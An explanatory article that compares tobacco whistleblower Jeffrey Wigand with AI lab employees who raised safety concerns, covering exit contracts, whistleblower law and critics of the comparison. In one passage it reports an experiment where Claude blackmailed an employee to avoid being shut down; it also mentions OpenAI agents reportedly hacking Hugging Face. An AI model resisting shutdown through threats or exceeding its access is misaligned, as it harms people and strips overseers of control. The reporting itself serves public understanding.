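# Jeffrey Wigand's tobacco disclosures as a precedent for AI lab whistleblowers

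## What Wigand disclosed and what it cost him

Jeffrey Wigand is an American biochemist who ran research and development at Brown & Williamson, then the third-largest cigarette maker in the United States, from January 1989 to March 1993. In 1995 he told the CBS programme "60 Minutes", and then lawyers for the state of Mississippi, that the company's executives knew nicotine was addictive while publicly denying it, and that a company lawyer had rewritten a scientific record. He broke a confidentiality agreement by talking to CBS. Frontline, the American documentary series, describes him as the highest-level whistleblower ever to come out of the tobacco industry.

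### Four years inside the company

Wigand had spent his career in health care, at companies including Pfizer and Johnson & Johnson, when Brown & Williamson hired him to help develop a cigarette that would cause less disease. It paid him $300,000 a year and gave him a staff of 243 and a budget of more than $30 million, according to *The Man Who Knew Too Much* (1996), Brenner's Vanity Fair profile of him. In *Testimony of Dr. Jeffrey Wigand Before the House Subcommittee on Workforce Protections* (2007), he said that executives told him at his job interviews that nicotine was highly addictive. Soon after he started, by his account, the company sent him to a Kansas City law firm, whose lawyers spent three days telling him that it was not, and that no study linked tobacco to disease.

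In September 1989, research chiefs from the companies of BAT Industries, Brown & Williamson's British parent, met in Vancouver and discussed how to make and test a safer cigarette. Wigand gave a copy of the 12 pages of minutes to Thomas Sandefur, then Brown & Williamson's president. Wigand testified that Sandefur ordered an in-house lawyer, J. Kendrick Wells, to rewrite them. Wells, who had not been in Vancouver, cut the minutes to two and a half pages and removed the scientific discussion. According to Wigand, the motive was to limit legal exposure, because a company that records its work on a "safer" cigarette comes close to admitting that the ones it already sells are unsafe, and a sick smoker's lawyers could demand that record in court. By his account, BAT's lawyers told the scientists in January 1990 that a lawyer would review every report and note before it entered the permanent files,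 and the safer-cigarette work moved to England.

Wigand stayed for three more years. He had a mortgage and a daughter who needed expensive medical care. He later told CBS that he essentially "took the money" and did his job. Senator Lautenberg attached the interview transcript to *Open Tobacco Hearings Are Needed* (1996), a speech in the Congressional Record.

Wigand says a dispute over coumarin, a sweet flavouring, ended his career. Manufacturers had removed it from cigarettes between 1986 and 1988. But the law requiring them to report additives to the government covered only cigarettes, and Brown & Williamson kept using coumarin in a pipe tobacco, Sir Walter Raleigh. In August 1992 Wigand received a draft report from the federal National Toxicology Program that classified coumarin as a carcinogen. He asked Sandefur to remove it at once. Wigand says Sandefur told him to keep looking for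 a substitute, because removing coumarin would spoil the taste and hurt sales. Wigand put his objection in a memorandum.

The company named Sandefur chief executive in January 1993 and dismissed Wigand on 24 March, citing poor performance and poor communication. Wigand's personnel records show good appraisals for three years and bad ones in the fourth, which fits both the company's account and his claim that his questions had become unwelcome.

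Wigand, who had a daughter with spina bifida, left with two years of salary and health cover. In September 1993 Brown & Williamson sued him for telling a colleague about his financial terms, and stopped both the salary and the health cover. The company restored them once he signed a stricter, lifelong confidentiality agreement, which barred him from discussing its internal workings unless a company lawyer was present or had approved his words beforehand. Wigand told Brenner that he would probably have gone away quietly if the company had left him alone.

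### The FDA, CBS and Mississippi

In early 1994 congressional staff investigating tobacco asked Wigand to testify. He replied that his agreement with Brown & Williamson obliged him to wait for a subpoena, and he reported the contacts to the company, as the agreement also required. In April he received two anonymous phone threats against his daughters. He told CBS that he did not know where the calls came from, but he never again reported a contact to the company.

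That same month the heads of seven tobacco companies testified under oath to a House subcommittee. "I believe that nicotine is not addictive," said Sandefur. Wigand watched the hearing on television and calls it the last straw. From May 1994 he met officials of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which was considering whether it could regulate cigarettes. He travelled under assumed names, came in by unmarked entrances and had the code name "Research", and his work with the agency did not make his name public. He taught the commissioner, David Kessler, and other staff how manufacturers design cigarettes and how ammonia compounds speed the absorption of nicotine. Tobacco companies tended to answer broad demands for papers with truckloads of them, and Brenner suggests that Wigand's help allowed the FDA to ask Brown & Williamson for particular documents.

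Wigand's dealings with CBS began in February 1994, when Lowell Bergman, a "60 Minutes" producer, found him to interpret a box of internal Philip Morris papers Bergman had received about cigarettes less likely to start fires. CBS paid Wigand $12,000 for the work. For more than a year, Wigand refused to discuss Brown & Williamson. He said he changed his mind in 1995 after reading two more sets of internal tobacco papers. That August, he recorded an interview with the correspondent Mike Wallace, and Bergman gave him a note promising that CBS would not broadcast it without Wigand's permission.

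On 12 September 1995 Ellen Kaden, CBS's general counsel, raised the danger of tortious interference, the legal wrong of inducing someone to break a contract with a third party. If CBS had induced Wigand to break his confidentiality agreement with Brown & Williamson, the company could sue CBS for the damage. Truth is a defence to libel, but it offers little help here because the wrong lies in inducing the breach. Shepard reported in *Fighting Back* (1996), an article for the American Journalism Review, that several media lawyers thought CBS was vulnerable only if it had given Wigand something of value. CBS had paid him the consulting fee and promised to protect him financially against a libel suit. But one specialist told her that no such claim against a news organisation had ever succeeded after publication.

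Financial interests also favored following the legal advice. CBS was about to merge with Westinghouse, and ABC had just settled a $10 billion suit by Philip Morris by apologizing and paying about $15 million in legal fees. The family of CBS's chairman, Laurence Tisch, controlled another cigarette maker, Lorillard, which was buying six brands from Brown & Williamson. His son Andrew was one of the seven executives who had testified in 1994. CBS denied that the merger influenced the decision, and Tisch denied any part in it. Kaden's concern had a real legal basis, so these interests do not prove that it was a pretext.

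Sources disagree about when CBS dropped the interview. Wigand says it was in October 1995. Shepard dates the order to early November, after six to eight weeks of argument. Her date fits the public record better, because The New York Times broke the news on 9 November and "60 Minutes" ran a version without Wigand on 12 November. Sources also disagree about whether Brown & Williamson had threatened to sue. Wigand says it had threatened to sue for billions, while Brenner writes that nobody had made such a threat when Kaden first objected. On 17 November the New York Daily News, which had obtained a draft transcript, named Wigand. Brown & Williamson sued him four days later, and CBS agreed to bear the cost.

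Mississippi offered Wigand the subpoena he had asked Congress for. The state was suing 13 tobacco companies to recover what it had spent on treating smokers, and it wanted his deposition, or sworn testimony taken outside the courtroom. A Kentucky court had meanwhile ordered him not to disclose what Brown & Williamson called trade secrets, and his lawyer warned him that he might go to jail on his return. He testified anyway, on 29 November 1995 in Pascagoula. The Mississippi judge sealed the testimony, as The Seattle Times reported in *Tobacco Insider Interviewed* (1995). Brown & Williamson asked for him to be held in contempt, but he did not go to jail. In early December the Kentucky Supreme Court suspended the order and agreed to hear his appeal, according to the press-freedom group RCFP in *Kentucky court gags tobacco researcher, Mississippi court orders him to testify* (1995).

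The deposition had been sealed for two months when The Wall Street Journal published extracts from it on 26 January 1996. The extracts repeated many of the charges Wigand had made to CBS, so the secrets were now public from a source other than the CBS interview. This cleared the way for "60 Minutes" to broadcast the interview on 4 February. Wallace told viewers that a lawsuit was still possible but that the story could no longer be kept off the air. According to *Mississippi Attorney General Seeks Deposition from New York PR*, in PR News, the attorney general later alleged that the leak came from John Scanlon, a public-relations consultant working for Brown & Williamson. Don Hewitt, the programme's executive producer, told Brenner that Scanlon had sent him two depositions and that, as far as he knew, one was under seal.

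### What other evidence confirmed

Wigand's most serious charge was that Sandefur had lied to Congress. He testified that company officers, Sandefur in particular, had often said they were in the nicotine delivery business. The company's lawyers denied the accusation but mostly attacked Wigand. One of them, Gordon Smith, called his life "a pattern of lies" and predicted that cross-examination would expose him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firm Chief Lied, Scientist Says*. Perjury was hard to prove because Sandefur had testified only about what he believed. The Justice Department investigated but charged none of the seven executives with perjury.

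Brown & Williamson's own documents were better evidence of what it knew than anyone's recollection. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a Louisville law firm, had copied thousands of pages of the company's confidential documents. They reached Stanton Glantz, a professor of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, who analysed them with colleagues in a series of articles in the Journal of the American Medical Association in the summer of 1995. The university put the documents online after defeating the company's lawsuit to stop it. Glantz told CBS that Brown & Williamson and its parent had known 30 years earlier that nicotine was an addictive drug and that smoking caused cancer, and had devised legal strategies to keep this from the public. In a 1963 memorandum, the company's general counsel, Addison Yeaman, wrote that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business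 of selling it.

None of that depended on Wigand. He had not seen the papers as an employee. Glantz showed them to him in June 1995, two months before the CBS interview, and Wigand told Brenner that he learned from them what two BAT research projects, code-named Ariel and Hippo, had been about. He was hardly an independent witness on the company's older research, because he had read the same papers as the people whose conclusions he supported.

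He could add what he had seen and heard between 1989 and 1993, a period that the documents, which ran from the 1950s to the 1980s, did not cover. His charges about those years fared unevenly:

- **Coumarin.** The company conceded the fact and disputed the danger. Its papers showed coumarin in the pipe tobacco until at least 1992. It had since removed the flavouring, but maintained that it had never put smokers at risk.
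- **Ammonia.** Wigand said that the company used ammonia compounds to strengthen the effect of nicotine without adding any. CBS found the process in the company's own manual for leaf blenders.
- **The Vancouver minutes.** Wells denied under oath that he had altered them, and testified that the then chief executive had assigned Wigand to produce the revised version. Wigand's own figures vary: 12 pages in 2007, about 18 on CBS and roughly 15 in Brenner's report of his testimony. Other papers lend the story some support, since Wells had once proposed removing sensitive research from the files as "deadwood" and telling staff to make no notes about it. They show a habit, though, and do not settle who cut these minutes.
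- **The safer cigarette.** Wigand said that Sandefur told him to drop the subject because such a product would expose every other brand to lawsuits. The company's lawyers called this absolutely false. The conversation rests on his word.

Frontline calls his deposition the single most important evidence to emerge from within the industry. That claim is easiest to defend as a judgement about litigation, because the states' lawyers now had a former senior executive who could answer questions, explain the chemistry and connect old memoranda with recent practice. It is too generous if it refers to addiction and cancer, where the documents were already enough to make the case.

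Ten years later, a federal court ruled against the industry in a racketeering case that the Justice Department had brought in 1999. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, Judge Gladys Kessler (2006), not to be confused with the FDA's David Kessler, found that the cigarette companies, including Brown & Williamson, had falsely denied and distorted the health effects of smoking for decades. Wigand lists the case among those in which he testified, but that does not show that the judge relied on him. Her findings go back to the early 1950s and draw on the companies' internal documents for what they knew, whereas Wigand had no first-hand knowledge of anything before 1989. The ruling supports his general charge of deception with much broader evidence than his own. It imposed only minor sanctions, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*.

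### The cost, and the end of the lawsuit

In late 1995 Brown & Williamson's side hired private investigators to investigate Wigand, and Scanlon to take the results to reporters. The 500-page dossier was titled *The Misconduct of Jeffrey S. Wigand Available in the Public Record*. It accused him of shoplifting, wife-beating and lying on his résumé, and included details as minor as a $95.20 claim for dry cleaning. The company gave it to The Wall Street Journal, which checked the main claims and reported on 1 February 1996 that many of the serious ones were based on scanty or contradictory evidence and that some were demonstrably untrue. Smith insisted that the dossier contained no material inaccuracies.

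Some of it was true. Police had arrested Wigand over a bottle of liquor, though the case ended without a conviction. His wife had also called them during a violent quarrel in October 1994, of which the couple gave Brenner conflicting accounts. Neither episode is relevant to his claims about nicotine. In judging his reliability, however, his earlier testimony to the Justice Department about cigarette fires does matter. He had testified, while his severance agreement was in force, that a safe cigarette was impossible and that he knew of no fraud by the company. He attributed the contradictions about fire safety to the agreement and to what he later read in the Philip Morris papers. A company lawyer had sat in on his testimony, as the 1993 agreement provided.

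The threats continued, and in January 1996 someone left a bullet in the family's mailbox. Armed guards lived with the family, and the high school where Wigand now taught science and Japanese posted a sheriff's deputy at his classroom door. One FBI agent told lawyers that Wigand himself was a suspect in the bullet case, but Brenner found no evidence for it. His salary had fallen from $300,000 to $30,000, and his wife filed for divorce. In the Kentucky lawsuit, the company's lawyers questioned him under oath for 11 days. No whistleblower statute protected him, and Wigand told Congress that he would have come forward sooner if one had.

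By June 1997, the attorneys general of 39 states were close to a $368 billion settlement with the tobacco industry, and they threatened to walk away unless Brown & Williamson dropped its suit against Wigand. The company did so, and the agreement of 20 June 1997 freed him. That agreement needed an Act of Congress, which never came. The Master Settlement Agreement was a separate contract, which 46 states signed with the companies in November 1998, more than a year after Wigand was freed, although in his 2007 testimony he also describes the end of the suit as a condition of that contract.

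Michael Mann's film *The Insider* (1999), with Russell Crowe as Wigand and Al Pacino as Bergman, is based on Brenner's article. It dramatises the threats, the failing marriage, the deposition and the quarrel inside CBS, and spends about as much time on Bergman's fight with his employers as on Wigand's disclosures. Brown & Williamson had contested much of this material years before the film came out. The company denied Wigand's account of his conversations with Sandefur, and its spokesman objected to the word "smear", saying the company was putting out facts about a liar.

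## Why AI lab employees are compared with Wigand

Wigand himself has compared the technology industry with tobacco, though he was talking about social media, not AI. In March 2026 a California jury found that Meta and YouTube had deliberately designed addictive products. Manor (2026) interviewed him for The Guardian the following week in *‘I always considered social media evil’*. He said his first thought about the litigation was that the companies were using advertisements to try to addict children, much as the tobacco industry had. *From tobacco to TikTok* (2026), an article in The BMJ, likewise placed the verdict in a line of public health lawsuits going back to the 1998 tobacco settlement.

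Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has compared AI firms with cigarette firms. Other links between tobacco and AI are looser. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote for the state's governor, cites both histories of smoking and work on AI whistleblowing. The National Whistleblower Center's *Jeffrey Wigand* profiles him as a tobacco whistleblower, and the center has endorsed a bill to protect AI whistleblowers. The comparison of contracts below goes further than these sources. It is an inference from the terms that Wigand and OpenAI's staff faced, and neither Wigand nor Amodei has made it.

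### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 after two years on its governance and safety teams. On 11 May he disclosed in an online comment that he had refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids criticising an organisation, even on the basis of public facts. He expected to lose his vested equity (shares or share-like units he had already earned) as a result. The equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth, and news outlets valued it at $1.7 million to $2 million, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that advises insiders at AI companies. He wrote that he wanted to remain free to criticise the company, though he was not yet sure what he would say. The confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still bound him.

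Six days later Kelsey Piper reported in Vox what the exit papers contained. People who signed promised never to criticise OpenAI, do anything that might damage its finances or reputation, or reveal that the agreement existed. People who refused, or who signed and later broke the terms, risked losing their vested equity. In two cases Piper reviewed, the papers expired after seven days. OpenAI appears to have used such terms since 2017, and more than 500 people may have signed them. The ban on mentioning the agreement helps explain why outsiders did not learn about it sooner.

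OpenAI backed down within days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on 18 May that the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity. He apologised and said he had not known about the provision, but Vox then reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had signed off on it. In a memo, OpenAI told former employees that it had never cancelled any vested units and never would. It released them from their non-disparagement obligations, except where these were mutual, and promised to remove the clause from its standard exit papers. Kokotajlo therefore did not lose the money he had risked.

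Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about AI, gave up his shares. Fortune (2026) criticised his warning as incomplete but said that this sacrifice protected him from the charge that he stood to profit.

### The two contracts side by side

| | Wigand's 1993 agreement | OpenAI's exit agreement, before May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What it forbade | Discussing the company's internal workings unless a company lawyer was present or had approved his words | Criticising OpenAI, harming its finances or reputation, or mentioning the agreement |
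| For how long | Life | Life |
| What the employer held back | The rest of two years' salary and health cover | Vested equity, worth $1.7–2 million in Kokotajlo's case |
| Who enforced it | Brown & Williamson, which could stop payment and sue | OpenAI, which could cancel equity but says it never did |

At $300,000 a year, Wigand's two years of salary came to $600,000. Brown & Williamson stopped paying after about six months, so it perhaps still owed him $450,000 when he signed. Kokotajlo had about four times as much at stake, or roughly twice as much after adjusting for three decades of inflation. The health cover is harder to value.

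The money at stake also differed. Brown & Williamson withheld future payments it had promised Wigand as severance, which is usually extra money a company gives departing employees, often in return for promises. OpenAI threatened to take back vested equity, which its staff had already earned. Both companies treated the agreement itself as secret, as Brown & Williamson's first lawsuit against Wigand showed.

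The main difference is that OpenAI's contract restricted more speech than the one Wigand broke. Wigand's contract protected the company's secrets but arguably left him free to say, as any doctor could, that cigarettes kill. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) points out that OpenAI's terms would have stopped former staff from criticising the company even on the basis of publicly known facts. A company can defend a confidentiality agreement as a way of keeping its research from competitors, but that defence does not cover a ban on repeating what newspapers have already printed. However, OpenAI abandoned its terms within days of the Vox report, while Brown & Williamson held Wigand to his until June 1997.

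### The complaint to the SEC

Some OpenAI employees argued that the contracts were illegal as well as unfair. On 1 July 2024 they wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, which forbids companies to impede people who want to report possible securities violations to it. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2024) published a letter to Altman that quotes their four allegations:

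- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep the agreements confidential, even though the agreements themselves contained securities violations.
- Employees had to give up the financial rewards that Congress had created for whistleblowers.

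The consent requirement closely resembles Wigand's 1993 terms. In The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*, Stephen Kohn, a lawyer for the employees, said the agreements also threatened staff with criminal prosecution under trade secret laws if they reported violations to federal authorities.

Five senators wrote to Altman on 22 July. OpenAI replied on 31 July that it had voided the non-disparagement terms for all current and former employees. It had also set up an anonymous "Integrity Line" in March, and said its handbook allowed reports to any government agency. Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) wrote the next day to ask for the revised contracts, how often employees had asked OpenAI for permission to speak to federal authorities, and whether it had agreed. Warren's office wrote on 8 August to ask which document governed if the handbook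 and a signed contract conflicted. An employer can rewrite a handbook at any time, but a contract binds the employee until the employer releases them. The SEC has not publicly announced any action on the complaint, so no ruling has tested the allegations.

### The Right to Warn letter

By then the contracts had helped to start a wider campaign. On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of frontier AI companies, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, represented the group without charge. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the letter gave few details. It asked AI companies to commit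 to four principles:

1. They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by holding back vested economic benefits.
2. They would provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
3. They would support open criticism and let staff raise concerns in public, provided that trade secrets stayed protected.
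4. They would not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

OpenAI had already conceded much of the first demand. Wigand would have needed the fourth, which covered public disclosure of confidential information, because he disclosed such information on television. The signatories accepted that employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and, once an adequate anonymous process existed, should use it first. Until then, they argued, employees should remain free to go to the public.

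Their legal argument was that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many AI risks are not yet regulated. The same limit might have left Wigand unprotected when he objected to coumarin in pipe tobacco, because its use apparently broke no law. Such protections were designed for complaints like that of Suchir Balaji, another former OpenAI employee, who accused the company of violating copyright law, and not for warnings that a company is about to release a dangerous but lawful model.

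Bullock and Arnold add that the law on new technology may stay unclear for years. When Napster launched its file-sharing service in 1999, nobody could be sure whether it was legal, and in 2005 the courts were still deciding how the law applied to its successors. An employee who has to prove illegality before speaking may have to wait just as long for the courts to settle the question.

At least one signatory has since been able to testify to Congress more easily than Wigand, whose contract required him to wait for a subpoena. William Saunders (2024) told a Senate committee in September 2024 that he had resigned from OpenAI because he had lost faith that AI companies would make responsible decisions on their own.

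### What the law protects in late 2026

Most of the leading American AI companies are in California, where Labor Code section 1102.5 already protected employees who report violations of any law to the government or inside their company. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* calls this law the most important existing protection for staff at frontier AI companies. The law's main gap, which the signatories described, is that it does not cover serious dangers when no law has been broken.

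Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It forbids developers of frontier models to retaliate against certain employees for reporting concerns, or to silence them by contract, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a punishment, the company must prove that it would have taken the same action anyway.

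The law therefore protects some warnings about lawful dangers, but only from staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The risk must also be catastrophic, which means that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Coumarin would not qualify, because a carcinogen harms smokers one at a time over many years. Nor would a chatbot that gradually made many users dependent on it.

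From August 2026, the EU's AI Act extends the Union's 2019 whistleblower directive to reports of infringements of the act. The directive covers only breaches of rules, but it defines them broadly enough to include conduct that defeats a rule's purpose. The AI Act also requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a failure to deal with a serious danger may be an infringement in Europe even if it would be lawful in much of the United States. The protection works through member states' national laws, so an employee in San Francisco could not rely on it in a Californian court.

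Grassley and senators from both parties introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody had broken the law. It would also make contractual waivers of these rights unenforceable, the provision aimed most directly at agreements like OpenAI's. Employees who won their cases could receive double back pay and their legal fees. Bullock and Arnold thought in mid-2025 that the bill was as likely to pass as any AI measure, but a year later it was still before Congress.

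The delay makes California's law more important, but that law has opponents in Washington. In December 2025, Transparency International U.S. (2025) and other groups warned that federal measures to override state AI laws would threaten whistleblowers. Later that month, President Trump signed an executive order that aims to block states from regulating AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. Such an order does not by itself repeal a state statute.

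The companies' own whistleblowing policies vary widely. The January 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gave Anthropic 10 out of 10 for stating explicitly that its agreements cannot prevent whistleblowing about safety. OpenAI and Google scored 7. Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies scored zero because they had disclosed no such protection. At the time, OpenAI was the only major AI company to have published its full whistleblowing policy, which prohibits retaliation and confirms the right to report to government agencies. But AIWI warns that the policy's promises may not be legally binding, and that the policy does not clearly separate investigations from the company's lawyers and executives.

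### One concern, three steps

Bullock and Arnold describe a hypothetical AI company whose tests show that a new model can, with some manipulation, plan and execute devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its employees think are easy to bypass, and misrepresents the test results in public. Suppose one of its safety testers in California reports this to her manager, then to a regulator and finally to a television programme.

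Many whistleblowers follow a route similar to Wigand's. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) found that half of the whistleblowers they studied first reported inside the organisation, but at least 83% eventually reported outside it. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation. Those figures come from lists of famous cases, so they may not hold for whistleblowers in general.

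| | Manager | Regulator | Television programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Protected if she reports a violation of law | Protected on the same condition | Not protected |
| SB 53 | Protected if the risk is catastrophic or the company has violated the act | Protected on the same condition, if she goes to the state attorney general or a federal authority | Not protected |
| EU rules, for staff in Europe | Protected if she reports an infringement of the AI Act | Protected on the same condition | Protected in limited circumstances |
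| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if passed | Protected if the danger is substantial and specific | Protected on the same condition | Not protected |

Her legal position with the manager and the regulator depends on how much damage the attacks could do. Bullock and Arnold put it at tens of millions of dollars, along with crippled infrastructure. That is far below SB 53's $1 billion threshold. Unless an attack could also kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, she would probably have to rely on the older statute. She would then need to argue that the company broke some law by misstating its results, an argument Bullock and Arnold consider highly uncertain. The federal bill would help her more because it sets no such threshold.

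If she went on television, she would be in much the same position as Wigand in 1995. No American law in the table would protect her, and her employer could sue her for breaking her confidentiality agreement. The programme's lawyers would have to consider tortious interference, as CBS's did. If she worked for OpenAI, she could now criticise it using public facts, but the test results would still be confidential. A colleague in Europe would have better prospects. The directive protects a public disclosure if a regulator has received a report and failed to act in time, normally within three months. It also protects a disclosure if the person reasonably believes the breach poses an imminent or manifest danger to the public.

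According to Beeble's *Inside the legal loophole that lets tech giants silence safety whistleblowers*, Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's xAI, is suing the company in a California state court. Kim says xAI fired him for raising safety concerns about its chatbot, Grok.

In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Two days earlier its president had signed a White House accord that commits AI companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by three advocates for whistleblowers, reports that Korbak had been a point of contact for an outside evaluator investigating how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures, and called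 it a "breach of trust" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The researchers replied that they had never dealt with outside parties beyond their job mandates. Balesni says he was told the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.

It is not yet clear whether this was retaliation, because OpenAI has published no evidence for its account and the three researchers dispute it. But if conversations with evaluators were the reason, the law may do little to help them, because SB 53 protects disclosures only to government authorities and to people inside the company, not to outside evaluators.

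## Why others reject the comparison

The best arguments against the Wigand parallel come from people who were discussing AI, not Wigand. Casey Newton, who writes the newsletter Platformer, criticised the Right to Warn letter, and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed fears about AI altogether. Reading their criticisms as objections to the parallel is an inference.

### AI executives announce the danger

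Tobacco executives publicly denied what their own companies' research had found, whereas some AI executives warn of the dangers themselves. "60 Minutes", which had broadcast Wigand's interview, profiled Anthropic in November 2025. In the profile, Dario Amodei warned that AI companies could end up like the cigarette companies, which knew of dangers and did not talk about them. Some reports attribute the remark to his sister Daniela, an Anthropic co-founder.

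Amodei's remark supports the parallel less than it seems to, because he was presenting openness as the way for AI companies to avoid behaving like tobacco companies, not accusing them of already doing so. Anthropic has published unflattering results about its own models, whereas Brown & Williamson kept its nicotine research in confidential files. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* describes an experiment in which researchers gave the company's AI model, Claude, control of an email account at a fictional firm. Claude found emails showing that the firm was about to shut it down and that the one employee who could prevent this was having an affair. It threatened to expose him unless he cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic also disclosed that a model had complied with dangerous requests, such as how to plan a terrorist attack, a fault it says it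 has fixed, as Rogelberg (2025) reported in *I'm deeply uncomfortable*.

In their letter, which Saunders (2024) reprinted in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, the Right to Warn signatories listed risks from entrenched inequality to human extinction and wrote that AI companies had themselves acknowledged these risks. An employee who revealed only that AI might kill people would therefore be repeating the industry's public position.

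But the signatories also wrote that the companies held substantial non-public information about what their systems could do, how well the safeguards worked and how great the different risks were. A chief executive can warn of catastrophe without mentioning that a particular safeguard failed last month. Admitting that failure probably also carries more legal risk, because it might give someone a legal claim over the company's present systems, which a forecast about future ones does not.

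Anthropic's disclosures weaken this reply but do not defeat it, because the company chose which results to publish and outsiders cannot tell what it left out. Amodei himself said in September 2026 that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. He has a commercial interest in presenting Anthropic as the honest competitor, but anyone who cites his frankness as proof that AI companies differ from tobacco companies still has to account for his accusation.

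### The 2024 letter named few facts

Wigand gave names, dates and substances. He said who had ordered a lawyer to rewrite the Vancouver minutes and which pipe tobacco still contained coumarin, and company papers confirmed the coumarin claim. Readers of the Right to Warn letter could check very little, because the signatories described categories of risk but no incidents.

On the day the letter appeared, Newton wrote in Platformer that anyone looking for "jaw-dropping allegations" would be disappointed. He found one specific complaint in the accompanying New York Times article: Kokotajlo said some employees believed that Microsoft had released a new version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied it at the time. Newton thought that people who signed such letters failed to connect their fears to their companies' products and decisions, and said little about what safe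 development would look like in practice. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had reportedly fired for leaking, published a 165-page paper the same day. Newton preferred it to the letter, though he thought its hypotheses could not yet be tested.

Newton also supplied the signatories' best defence. He acknowledged that their charges might seem thin because confidentiality agreements forbade them to say more, and he concluded that AI company staff should be able to talk about the risks they see. The signatories were asking for permission to disclose, so faulting them for disclosing little is rather like faulting Wigand for making congressional staff wait for a subpoena.

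Three months later Saunders, one of the signatories, gave the Senate some of the missing detail. He testified that for long periods OpenAI had security vulnerabilities that would have let him, or hundreds of other engineers, bypass its access controls and steal its most advanced AI systems, including GPT-4. He said the company was telling the public at the time that it took security seriously. He also testified that OpenAI's Superalignment team, created to work out how to control systems that might manipulate their supervisors or hide misbehaviour, no longer existed. Its leaders and many of its main researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed.

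In his security claim, Saunders, like Wigand, described a gap between what a company said and what it did, and OpenAI's internal records could confirm or refute him. But his claim has less support than Wigand's charges. In his opening statement, Saunders gave no dates, described no individual flaw and cited no internal document, so the claim rests on his word, as does Wigand's account of being told to drop the safer cigarette.

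His testimony also partly supports Newton's criticism. If a former employee could tell senators this in September, the signatories could perhaps have said more in June, after OpenAI had dropped its non-disparagement terms. However, their confidentiality agreements remained, and it is probably safer to describe a company's weaknesses at the invitation of a Senate committee than in an open letter.

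### Nobody can count the deaths

Researchers had been counting smokers' deaths for decades by the time Wigand spoke, but the gravest AI risks are forecasts, and people who know the technology well disagree widely about them. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science (research into making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) at Anthropic. In September 2026 he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10% (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). The same month, Huang called the worries "made up" (Martindale, 2026, *AI leaders clash over safety fears*).

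Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, and there are no past cases to check it against. He also stressed that he considered the risk from current models low, according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*. He was worried about superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, which might emerge once AI systems help develop their own successors.

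Other critics suspect that the warnings serve the companies' interests. On one view, they make a product seem all-powerful, which helps a company about to sell shares. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to do so in September 2026, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). In a letter that month, Darren Jones, a former chief secretary to the British prime minister, mentioned claims of "marketing hype" without endorsing them. He argued that governments should step in whether or not they were true.

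In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers had used AI in a large cyberattack. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a worried American senator that he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are meant to restrain. LeCun thought the aim was to have open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, regulated out of existence.

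If either suspicion is right, the incentives are the reverse of those in tobacco. Brown & Williamson stood to lose money if people believed Wigand, and it fought him, whereas an AI researcher who says the technology could end humanity may be helping to sell it.

Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic that September, anticipated the charge and wrote that his warning was not a "marketing stunt". He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he would not gain from a higher Anthropic valuation because he had left before any of his equity there vested, though he still holds equity in OpenAI, where he worked before Anthropic.

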